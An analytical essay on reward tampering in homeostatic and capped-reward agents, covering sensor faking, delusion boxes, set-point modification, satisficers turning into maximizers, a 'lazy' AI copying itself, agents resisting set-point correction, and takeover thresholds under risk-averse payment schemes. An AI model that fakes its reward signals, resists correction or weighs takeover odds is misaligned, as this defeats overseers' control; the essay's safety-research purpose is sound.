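The household robot is certain of its reward for the current minute, because the program computes it from the sensor reading, but it is uncertain about future rewards. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its charger will break and that it would then lose 100 points. The expected loss is 1 point. A spare charger that reduces the chance of losing those points to 0.1 per cent reduces the expected loss by 0.9 points, and another that reduces the chance to 0.01 per cent reduces it by a further 0.09. If collecting chargers carries no penalty, the robot should keep collecting them.

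An agent will rest if its objective also includes a penalty for effort. If each recount subtracts 0.001 points, the agent that is 99.99 per cent sure of its paperclip count stops counting, because it can gain at most 0.0001 by continuing. The ceiling is an advantage here, because an unbounded maximizer might ignore the same small penalty, since it may always find some project worth more than 0.001 points.

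The agent may be able to avoid this effort by delegating the work. A reader of the essay by Pihlakas and Three Laws imagined a "lazy" AI that finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant and therefore doesn't build a fortress around its paperclips. It could rent a server, copy its own code without the laziness and let the copy keep raising the probability of success. Having several needs wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could attend to its other needs while the copy built the fortress.

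Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but said that making a copy would have drawbacks for the original agent. The agent would be liable for whatever the copy did, and building the copy might interfere with its other needs. He also said that he regards homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. His reply is reasonable if the agent's objective counts harm done by the copy, but a ceiling on reward doesn't ensure that it does.

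### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

A satisficer needs only a good enough option, so it seems to avoid endless checking. In Armstrong's version, the agent values each paperclip equally and stops once the expected number reaches 9. Being 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips is enough, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent is unstable if it can modify itself. A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected number of paperclips, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a lower one. So, leaving aside cases where others punish maximizers,

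expected paperclips with a maximizer ≥ expected paperclips with a satisficer

If a satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its threshold, it may be easier for it to turn itself into a maximizer and leave the planning to its new self. Its objective doesn't penalize this, because every outcome that meets or exceeds the threshold is equally acceptable, however the satisficer gets there. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers explicitly and carefully rule out this move.

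A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer or behaving like one. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her threshold. Her expected number before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss. She could also do so by committing to a whole strategy in advance, but then she would be behaving like a maximizer.

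Other commenters replied that the argument depends on what is capped. Sally caps the expected number of paperclips, so she averages over all outcomes first and stops caring once the average reaches 9. If she instead capped each outcome before averaging, so that 10 paperclips were worth no more than 9, both strategies on the game show would be worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, and she would gain nothing by rewriting herself.

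The two kinds of cap also treat gambles differently. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields 10 paperclips in expectation, so it fully satisfies an agent that caps the expected number at 9. It is almost worthless to an agent that caps each outcome at 9, because that agent values even a win at only 9 paperclips and would almost never win.

Armstrong accepted the distinction but said that an agent that caps each outcome is a maximizer with a bounded objective. He is right, and the same is true of homeostatic agents. Their drive can't go below zero in any outcome, so the game-show argument doesn't apply to them. If the drive is two-sided, they also have a reason not to build a machine that makes unlimited paperclips, because it would overshoot the set-point. They may still gain by building a more tireless version of themselves with the same set-point, as the lazy AI does.

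### The further step to tampering

None of the four premises is about tampering. The conclusion that satiable drives make wireheading less attractive needs a fifth premise, that the ceiling keeps the gain from tampering too small to outweigh its drawbacks. The ceiling limits the total reward from tampering, but the gain also depends on how much reward the agent can get without it. If the robot's maximum reward is 100, tampering can add at most 10 when its best policy without tampering gets 90, but up to 95 when that policy gets only 5.

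Pihlakas and Three Laws discuss Goodhart's law and specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, but not interference with the reward signal. Pihlakas thinks specification gaming should be impossible in his grid worlds because the scoring combines several concave objectives. Even if he is right, this is little evidence about wireheading, because the grid worlds contain food, drink, coins and hazards, but nothing that lets an agent alter its own signals of hunger or thirst.

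In an online comment, Pihlakas says that objectives protecting human needs, such as control over AI and freedom from its influence, would help prevent an AI from moving towards wireheading. He may have meant AIs that wirehead people rather than themselves. In either case, he relies on what the objectives are about, not on their having a ceiling.

In a footnote, Millidge describes homeostatic loops as one of the main ways the brain prevents itself from wireheading, and calls their success surprising but partial. He expects that many people would remove these loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up tolerance. Removing them would be reward-function tampering, in the terms used here, and would appeal to people because they want pleasure as well as balance. An agent that wants only balance would gain nothing from the change if it judged it by its current reward function.

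The discussion of Armstrong's argument includes a case in which a satisficer has a motive to block information once it is satisfied. Suppose that after its expected number of paperclips reaches the threshold, the satisficer must never let that expectation fall below the threshold again. It can ensure this by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it then receives no bad news that could lower the expectation.

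*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies satiation to the problem of AIs subverting their developers. Training may give an AI unintended desires that take few resources to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores, and the best way to satisfy them may be to get around the developers' control. Under the proposal, developers would give the AI what it wants as long as they don't catch it misbehaving. The AI would then have less reason to subvert them, much as people who have enough to eat have less reason to steal food.

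In the proposal's main example, the AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any gamble with more than a 1 per cent chance of getting 0. The developers promise it a reward of 1 for every task, so it has a reason to seize control only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep their promise. If it is 90 per cent confident, the threshold is 89.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the AI has no other, more ambitious goals. Redwood Research warns that if 10 per cent of an AI's motivation is a desire for power, satisfying the other 90 per cent could leave that desire to determine its behaviour.

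Another post, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggests deliberately training an AI to have a satiable desire for a score. Developers would satisfy the desire just by telling the AI, truthfully, that it will get full marks whatever it does. The score it wants would not be a number stored in a computer. The post acknowledges that this would not stop cheating that has become a reflex, because it no longer depends on wanting a score.

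These proposals add a condition that the general argument leaves out: the agent has an easy, reliable and honest way to be satisfied. Developers can give a language model the maximum reward with almost no effort, whereas the household robot has to drive to its charger and wait.

### Long gambles

The argument is most convincing for gambles with small chances of enormous rewards. Suppose an agent can have 90 points for certain or a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 points. An unbounded maximizer values the gamble at 1,000 points and takes it. If no outcome can be worth more than 100 points, the gamble is worth at most 1 point and the agent takes the 90. The bound has this effect even if the agent doesn't avoid effort or stop acting once its drives are satisfied.

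Thornley and MacAskill (2026) base a safety proposal on the same idea in *Risk-Averse AIs*. They would train AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value, so that an AI would choose 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They want this as an extra line of defence in case an AI turns out to have bad goals. They explain that if an AI values every unit of resources equally and has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation worthwhile. If the AI instead places no value on resources beyond a millionth of the universe, slightly more than half of a millionth would be enough.

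Developers can realistically train such an AI only on small gambles, but they need its caution to extend to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) train the language model Qwen3-8B to avoid risk when the stakes are low, then investigate whether it stays cautious when they are enormous.

A ceiling alone doesn't make an agent cautious. If an agent gets 1 point for having at least 9 paperclips and nothing for having fewer, it will give up a guaranteed 8 paperclips for a 1 per cent chance of 9. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it makes the agent's utility concave. A guaranteed deviation of 30 carries a penalty of 900 points, whereas an even chance of 0 or 60 carries an average penalty of 1,800, so the agent prefers the guaranteed deviation. If the penalty were the deviation itself, both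 options would average 30 and the agent would be indifferent.

The advantage also shrinks as the odds improve. If the agent can choose between 90 points for certain and a 95 per cent chance of 100, the gamble is worth 95 points on average, so the agent takes it even though no outcome can be worth more than 100.

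## Why an agent rewarded for sensed balance can gain by faking it

A ceiling on reward makes long shots unattractive, but it gives an agent no reason to refuse a small gain that is almost certain. An agent with homeostatic reward may find such a gain in its own sensors. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on a reading, and on the real quantity only through that reading.
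2. The agent can change the reading by a route that bypasses the real quantity.
3. That route costs less than the honest one, or works more reliably.
4. The agent knows this and chooses the policy with the highest expected return.

Such an agent will prefer to fake the reading. None of the premises depends on how high the reward can go. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. This reward leads a moderately intelligent agent to try to win. A more intelligent one would realize that it can modify its sensors so that they always report a reward of 1. If it expects to win 80 per cent of its games without tampering and lose the rest, its average reward is 0.6 per game, and modifying the sensors raises that to 1.

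Homeostatic agents satisfy the premise about readings because a program can't compute a drive from the battery itself. It needs a number from a sensor. If D̂₀, D̂₁, D̂₂ and so on are the drives that the program computes from the readings, the household robot's return under drive reduction is

return = D̂₀ − (1 − γ)(D̂₁ + γD̂₂ + γ²D̂₃ + …)

This is the earlier formula with sensed drives in place of real ones. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem that earning the most reward is equivalent to staying closest to the set-points therefore applies to the sensor's readings, and to the battery itself only while the sensor works.

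The premise about effort is easier to doubt, because opening a panel and bridging two contacts may take more effort than a trip to the charger. But the need returns, so the robot has to make the trip every evening. Suppose each trip takes 1 point of effort and bridging the contacts takes 20. A robot that plans for only one evening should recharge, but one that barely discounts the future should bridge the contacts if it expects to run for more than 20 days. This calculation leaves aside whether the robot would still receive reward with a flat battery. A penalty for effort helps make a satisfied agent rest, but it also strengthens the incentive to fake balance when doing so ends the work permanently.

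Faking the reading can also be more reliable than charging. A robot can reduce its expected loss from a broken charger by collecting spares, but some risk always remains. If it bridges the contacts instead, the reading stays at 100 whether or not any charger works.

The robot also has to know that its reward follows the reading. An agent that learns from experience may start with two explanations of its reward, one based on the charge and the other on the reading. While the sensor works, both fit everything it observes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that observation can't settle such a question in the designers' favour. If people send a large reward to show that something satisfied them, an agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this. The robot could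 test its two explanations by bridging the contacts for a few minutes. It would still receive full reward as the battery drained, which is evidence for the explanation based on the reading, and that explanation favours tampering.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out when an ideal planner would tamper with its observations. Their agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows how an agent with unlimited reasoning would act.

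Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. The box can change the inner environment's observations before the agent receives them. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program. In the household robot, the two contacts behind the panel serve as the box.

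**The reward-seeking agent.** This agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, as part of its observation, and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. The agent doesn't know for certain that the box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to tampering as they can. They assume that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest behaviour earns the maximum. The average values per step are then

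using the box: at least P × 1

not using the box: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

Using the box is better if P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄), which simplifies to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects no reward from honest behaviour will use the box once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to 67 per cent if its average reward from honest behaviour is 0.5, and to 91 per cent if that average is 0.9. The agent may use the box when it is less sure than this, because the assumptions are unfavourable to using it. The threshold reaches 100 per cent only if the agent can already get the maximum reward honestly, in which case it has nothing to gain from the box.

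The ceiling raises this threshold. If the box could display a reward of 100 while honest behaviour still earned at most 1, the condition would become P > 1/(101 − r̄), and an agent with an honest average of 0.9 would use the box once it was about 1 per cent sure of it, instead of 91 per cent. A ceiling can therefore deter an agent from tampering when it is unsure of the result, but not when it understands the method well.

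Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument and notes that an agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. He also points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box. This is a substantial assumption, since an agent that does well honestly may have little reason to look for such a box.

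The goal-seeking agent is closer to one with a satiable drive. It gets 1 point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and nothing at any other time. It can reach the goal only once, so its total can never exceed 1. Each step of delay halves the value of success (a discount factor of 0.5), so the agent prefers to succeed early.

Suppose it would take k steps to reach the goal honestly, and n steps for the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Using the box is worth at least P × (½)ⁿ, and not using it is worth (½)ᵏ. The agent therefore uses the box if

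P > (½)ᵏ⁻ⁿ

If the honest route takes ten steps and the fake takes one, the threshold is (½)⁹, or about 0.2 per cent, so the agent will try the box even when it is almost sure that there isn't one. It gains by tampering because the reward comes sooner, though it is no larger.

The threshold is this low because the agent is extremely impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving the same nine steps would justify using the box only if the agent were more than 91 per cent sure of it. If faking balance takes as long as restoring it, the agent has no reason to prefer faking it.

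The same calculation applies to a homeostatic agent that can remove its whole drive in one move, either honestly or by faking, if a failed attempt at faking earns no reward. Both options remove the same drive, so its size cancels out if neither option takes any effort. A robot with a drive of 5 then needs the same confidence that faking will work as one with a drive of 50.

Ring and Orseau considered two other agents. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and it uses the box to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out possible environments. Ring and Orseau argue that its ideal version would not use the box consistently, because it would learn little about the inner environment from output it had programmed itself. All four agents have bounded utility at each step,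 but three use the box and one largely avoids it because they value different things.

The reward-seeking agent can use the box to overwrite its reward and keep the rest of its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that it may then behave as if its only aim were to survive. The goal-seeking agent has to overwrite the observations themselves, so it can no longer perceive its environment.

If a homeostatic robot plans its trips with the same battery reading that determines its reward, faking the reading also deprives it of information it needs. Everitt and colleagues note that using the same observations for both purposes weakens the motive to tamper. If the robot has a separate gauge for planning, it can fake the reward reading and still measure its true charge.

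### Paths from action to reward

Designers rarely know the numbers they would need to calculate these thresholds. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a test that needs only a list of what affects what. They use a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and nodes for the relevant facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. For the robot, the diagram includes these two paths:

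action → charge → reading → drive → reward

action → wiring → reading → drive → reward

The test is for what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. The robot has this incentive for its wiring if it could change its expected reward by choosing how its action affects the wiring, separately from the action's other effects. They prove that this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the wiring to the utility.

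Such a path exists here, so the robot may have an incentive to tamper with the wiring. It has an incentive to influence the reading even when it only recharges, because recharging earns reward only by raising the reading. The diagram therefore needs a separate node for the wiring to distinguish tampering from recharging.

The test excludes side effects. The robot's wheels wear down the carpet, but no arrow runs from the carpet to its reward, so it has no motive to damage the carpet even if every good policy does so. The test also excludes things the robot can't influence. The robot would benefit from preventing power cuts, but no arrow runs from its actions to the power station. Likewise, no arrow would run from its actions to a perfectly sealed sensor. Designers can also try to remove the arrow from the sensor to the reward.

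A content recommender shows how the test applies to a less obvious kind of tampering. The system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. If the system is rewarded for the number of clicks, a path runs from its decision through the user's opinions to its reward. It may then gain by showing posts that make users more emotional, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

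*Agent Incentives* examines incentives, meaning what the best policies would gain from controlling something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) examines intentions, meaning the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, and shows that an intention requires the same kind of path as an incentive. If no path runs through the wiring, the robot can neither gain by altering it nor intentionally alter it for gain.

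Designers can change the shape of the reward function by squaring the deviation, limiting the reward for each minute or not counting reward above a threshold, but the wiring still affects the sensor reading and the reading still affects the reward. A ceiling on the reward therefore can't guarantee that the robot has no motive to tamper.

However, a path in the diagram doesn't prove that the robot has a motive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, and those may not be the actual numbers. They also acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

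The shape of the reward function can affect whether an agent has a motive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues make an exception for an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, since it has nothing to gain by changing that function. A satiable agent is sometimes in a similar position. A threshold agent that has already collected all the reward that counts would gain nothing by altering its sensor, and neither would a robot whose battery is full and can be kept full without effort or risk. The diagram still contains the path for both agents, and the robot's motive returns as soon as keeping the battery full takes effort or becomes uncertain.

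Finding out whether a particular agent has a motive therefore requires a calculation, like the one Metoyer used to find a motive for using the reset button despite the ceiling.

### Three ways to fake a drive of zero

The program that computes a homeostatic agent's drive uses a sensor reading, a set-point and a rule for comparing them, and the agent might be able to tamper with any of these. Suppose the robot's charge is 20 and its set-point is 100, so its drive is 80. The table compares recharging with three kinds of tampering.

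| Route | What the robot changes | Computed drive afterwards | Computed drive once the battery has lost 10 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | The charge, from 20 to 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Faking the reading | The reading, which stays at 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving the set-point | The set-point, from 100 to 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Rewriting the calculation | The program, which always returns 0 | 0 | 0 |

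If the robot lowers its set-point, it still needs to charge, but to the wrong level. It will go to the charger when its charge drops to 10 and leave when it reaches 20. With a two-sided drive, it will also avoid charging past 20. To escape the need completely, it would have to lower the set-point again whenever the battery drained. Faking the reading or rewriting the calculation removes the need in one step.

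The routes also differ when an agent has several needs. If the robot's motor is also too hot, faking the battery reading leaves the part of the drive caused by the motor's heat, so the robot has to tamper with a second sensor. Rewriting the calculation reduces the whole drive to zero in one step. Having several needs may make faking sensor readings harder, but it doesn't protect against an agent that can change the program. It also doesn't help if one action resets every need, as Metoyer's button did.

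### Judging the future by present set-points

Whether an agent has a motive to move its set-point depends on which set-point it uses to evaluate the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied this question for agents that can change their own utility functions. These agents assign every moment a utility between 0 and 1 and discount later moments.

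One type of agent, called hedonistic, evaluates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that time. Its best policy is to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. This earns the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A hedonistic robot would move its set-point to its current charge despite the ceiling on its utility.

Another type, the realistic agent, judges the whole future by its current utility function and accounts for how changing that function would change its later behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that it changes itself only in ways that leave its behaviour optimal by its original function. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because its future self would then rate every move equally and win fewer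 games.

Agents can also be oblivious to the effects of modifying themselves. An agent that evaluates the future by its current function, but assumes it will keep acting as before, is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it might damage itself by accident.

This is why the household robot, if it is realistic, would not move its set-point or rewrite the calculation. Its charge is 20 and its present set-point is 100, so measured against that set-point, a future in which it never recharges has a drive of at least 80 every minute, whatever its altered program would compute.

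The agent may still bridge the contacts, because its present rule assigns zero drive to a reading of 100. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their theorem doesn't prevent the chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that it gives a high reward without a win.

The robot would gain nothing by bridging the contacts if it applied its present rule to the charge it predicts instead of the reading it predicts, because bridging them would leave its drive at 80 or more. Hibbard's proposal is based on this idea and has the agent compute utility from a learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations.

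Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't protect the set-point in this way. A standard agent tries to maximize the reward it will actually receive, which depends on the rule in force when the reward is given, so it may gain by moving its set-point if it can. To prevent this, designers have to build an agent that scores every future it predicts with its current rule. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

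A drawback of this protection is that it can make the robot resist changes to its set-point. Suppose the designers want to lower the set-point to 80 so the battery lasts more years. Under the robot's present rule, this would mean a drive of 20 every minute, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas and Three Laws expect a satisfied agent to have no strong reason to stop people from giving it new targets. That may be true of an agent that simply rests once its needs are met, but not of one that anticipates what it would do under the new targets.

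Everitt and colleagues describe a way around this problem. The agent can plan as if its current rule would guide all its later actions, even though the rule may change. It then has no motive to cause or resist a change. They compare the two designs in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds world where the agent starts with a mistaken rule that rewards rocks, and a user corrects the rule if the agent passes by. An agent that anticipates the effect of the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores the effect doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

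Both designs assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose several household robots share a charger that serves whichever robot has the highest computed drive. A robot could raise its set-point to get to the front of the queue. This could be worthwhile even when judged by its present set-point, because the robot would recharge sooner.

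## How strong the motive is: a worked comparison

A household robot that could gain by faking its battery reading may still leave the sensor alone, because it might break the sensor or get caught by its owner. The highest risk of failure a robot would accept is a convenient measure of how strong its motive is.

Three hypothetical robots differ only in their rewards. Each plans with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, so 1 point a minute forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Each can either work honestly forever or make one attempt to fake its reading, and it can't undo a failed attempt.

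The homeostatic robot loses points whenever it senses an unmet need. It can meet its needs honestly, but it loses 0.1 points a minute for the effort, so honest work is worth −10. If it successfully fakes meeting them, it senses no unmet needs and makes no effort, which is worth 0. If the fake fails, it loses 1 point a minute forever, which is worth −100.

The capped robot has no needs, only an ordinary reward of at most 1 a minute. It earns 0.9 a minute by honest work. A successful fake earns the full 1, and a failed fake earns nothing.

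The unbounded robot gets a reward of 1 per minute for doing its task. Its reward has no upper limit, so it can get a million per minute by faking its reading. If the attempt fails, it also gets nothing.

| Robot | Honest work | Fake succeeds | Fake fails | Highest risk of failure it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | −10 | 0 | −100 | 10% |
| Capped | 90 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Unbounded | 100 | 100 million | 0 | 99.9999% |

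If the fake has an even chance of failing, the homeostatic and capped robots keep working, while the unbounded robot's expected reward from trying it is about 50 million points. The ceiling accounts for this whole difference, because the capped robot has no set-point and accepts the same risk as the homeostatic robot. The capped robot's reward is always 1 point a minute higher than the homeostatic robot's, but this doesn't affect their choices as long as both run for the same time.

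### The tampering gain

Let W be the return from the best honest policy, S the return if the fake succeeds, F the return if it fails, and q the probability of failure. The tampering gain is

gain = (1 − q)S + qF − W

which is the same as

gain = (S − W) − q(S − F)

Here S − W is how much a perfect fake would add to the honest return, and S − F is the difference between success and failure. As long as success is better than failure, the agent gains by tampering if

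q < (S − W)/(S − F)

For the homeostatic robot, the right-hand side is 10/100. If the attempt takes effort, the gain falls by that amount. An effort of 5 points would halve the risk the homeostatic robot accepts, and 10 points would remove its motive. Neither would make a noticeable difference to the unbounded robot.

Koen Holtman made an earlier version of this comparison in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). His agent makes paperclips, and its reward is the count reported by a sensor. An agent that tampered with the sensor might set the count to around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so tampering would be very attractive even with a 1 per cent chance of success. Holtman suggests ignoring any count above a limit, say 5,000 at each step, set at a high estimate of what the agent could really produce. This limits the benefit of tampering without changing how much production the agent loses while it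 tampers. He expects this to be enough in some cases.

By the formula, the strength of the motive depends on how closely the limit matches the agent's real output. If the agent makes 4,500 paperclips a step and a failed attempt would leave it with none, it accepts a 10 per cent risk of failure. If it makes only 500, it accepts a 90 per cent risk. A limit of 4,000 would remove the more productive agent's motive, but also its reason to make its last 500 paperclips. Holtman proposes letting people update the limit during the agent's lifetime.

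### Making failure worse

Designers can also reduce the gain by lowering F. Holtman would put alarms around the sensor and the computer and penalize the agent if it sets one off. In his example, the penalty is 200 times the most that tampering could ever earn. With a limit of 5,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, tampering can earn at most 500,000, so the penalty is 100 million. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of getting past the alarms still faces an expected penalty of 1 million, which is more than it could gain.

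Such penalties are practical only if the reward has a ceiling. If a fake has a 1 per cent risk of failure, the designers have to make failure worth less than −900 points to deter the capped robot, and less than about −9.9 billion to deter the unbounded one. If the unbounded robot then finds a way to earn a billion points a minute instead of a million, the penalty has to be a thousand times larger.

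Even when the reward has a ceiling, a very large penalty can have side effects. Holtman warns that such a penalty would give the agent a reason to build all kinds of defences around the alarmed areas, which would waste resources and might endanger bystanders.

### Why smaller rewards don't help

Making all the rewards a hundred times smaller doesn't weaken the motive, because S, W and F shrink by the same factor and the agent still accepts the same risk.

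Suppose the designers divide the unbounded robot's rewards by a million. A successful fake then earns 1 a minute, the same as the capped robot's maximum, while honest work earns 0.000001. The robot still accepts any risk below 99.9999 per cent, and adding a ceiling of 1 a minute doesn't change that. A ceiling weakens the motive only if honest work earns a large share of what the ceiling allows.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) base a design on this principle in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent is a variant of AIXI whose real rewards are close to the highest it believes possible. One way to achieve this is to squeeze the real rewards into the range from 1 − δ to 1, where δ is small, while the agent believes they could be as low as 0. Equivalently, the real rewards can stay between 0 and 1 while the agent believes they could fall to −L, where L = 1/δ − 1. The two methods differ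 only in the scale of the rewards.

If δ is 0.01, L is 99. Suppose the capped robot believed a failed fake would bring −99 a minute instead of 0. The difference between success and failure would grow from 100 to 10,000, and the risk it accepts would fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The agent never actually receives −L, but the possibility deters it because it can't rule out such a loss in a situation unlike any it has experienced. When its expected reward drops too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning will never cause a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This could prevent many forms of tampering, but not any that a mentor has already used.

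Changing the scale of only some rewards does affect behaviour. Drive-reduction rewards, which telescope, give an unmet need only a hundredth of the weight that the per-minute penalty does here. If the homeostatic robot had drive-reduction rewards and still lost 0.1 points a minute for effort, it would lose 1 point by neglecting its needs forever and 10 by meeting them. It would have no reason to fake anything, because it could stop working. To restore the original choice, the designers would also have to divide the points lost for effort by 100.

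### Comfort and deprivation

The homeostatic robot's motive to fake depends heavily on how easily it can meet its needs. Because it loses 1 per minute if faking fails, the highest risk of failure it accepts equals its loss per minute when it acts honestly.

| Honest loss per minute | Return from honest work | Highest risk of failure it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | −10 | 10% |
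| 0.5 | −50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | −80 | 80% |

The first row might describe a robot with a charger in every room, and the last row one whose only charger rarely works. Deprivation strengthens the motive because the robot has more to gain from success and less to lose from failure. If honest work is as bad as failure, the robot will try a fake however small its chance of success, just as a truly unbounded agent would for a large enough reward. The unbounded robot's motive, by contrast, hardly depends on its circumstances. If its honest earnings fell from 1 a minute to 0.2, the risk it accepts would rise by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

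Metoyer found a similar pattern in his calculations. The reset button added 0.012 to the return when the agent's needs grew slowly, and 0.048 when they grew four times as fast.

The motive depends more on the robot's prospects than on its present need. Suppose its battery is flat but it is one minute from a reliable charger. It will lose 1 point in the next minute and 0.001 points per minute after that, so honest work is worth about −1.1. It will accept a risk of at most 1.1 per cent, even though its drive is at its maximum.

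Scarcity can affect attitudes to risk in other ways too. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines agents that must survive on a limited budget. It describes how the need to survive can lead an agent to stop choosing the option with the highest expected reward. The agent may instead choose the option with the best chance of survival, or the one with the best possible outcome, however bad its other possible outcomes. The deprived robot, by contrast, maximizes its expected return throughout, and takes gambles that are unlikely to succeed only because honest work has become worth so little.

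If the loss from not faking comes from unmet needs rather than effort, squaring the penalty makes the robot more cautious. Suppose the robot can never get its battery above 90 per cent, and a failed fake would leave the battery flat. With a plain penalty, the robot loses 0.1 a minute by not faking, so it accepts up to a 10 per cent risk that the fake fails. With a squared penalty, it loses only 0.01 a minute and accepts up to a 1 per cent risk. The effect is weaker when the shortage is severe. A robot that is always 80 per cent short of charge still accepts up to a 64 per cent risk under the squared penalty.

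Keramati and Gutkin found this kind of caution in a simulation. Their agent could stay in either of two compartments that provided the same amount of energy on average. It learned to prefer the one where the amount varied less, because rare large deviations raise the drive more than frequent small ones. But this caution doesn't require a set-point, because designers could give the capped robot a reward with the same curve.

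A different curve would make an agent's caution independent of how much it already has. Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs towards a utility function that gives w dollars a value of

1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the AI already has some money, the value of every further gain shrinks by the same factor, and rescaling all the values equally doesn't change the AI's choices.

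Such an AI would choose a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars over a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. Once the payment is large enough, offering more money would hardly make the AI more cooperative, and making payment more likely would have a much larger effect. If it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will pay, cooperation can't be worth more than 51 per cent of its maximum utility, so it will try to take over even at a nearly 49 per cent risk of failure. If it were 99 per cent sure of a large payment, it would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent.

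### Small gains that are almost certain

All three robots would use a fake that was certain to work. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues noted this limit of reward capping, which can't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. They added that designers might need to cap total reward instead of reward per step. For example, if only the first 90 points of the capped robot's return counted, honest work would earn all of them and even a perfect fake would add nothing.

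In that case, S equals W and the gain from a perfect fake is zero, as it is for a robot that can keep its battery full without effort or risk. Such a robot is indifferent to a perfect fake but not averse to it, so it might still pull out its sensor for another reason, such as to use the wire.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out a similar weakness in proposals to make AI systems indifferent to being shut down. Such a system may still take its shutdown button apart if it can use the parts for something else.

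An agent is averse to tampering only if the gain from tampering is negative. If the homeostatic robot loses 0.1 points a minute by working honestly and the fake has a 30 per cent risk of failure, the gain is 10 − 30 = −20. Tampering would then be worthwhile only if it brought more than 20 points of other benefits.

Extreme risk aversion can make a small, reliable gain more attractive than a larger, uncertain one. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars or try to steal 10 dollars with a 99 per cent chance of success. With the utility function above, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. If the AI is ten times as risk-averse, so that the exponent contains 0.1 instead of 0.01, it steals, because cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing has 0.63.

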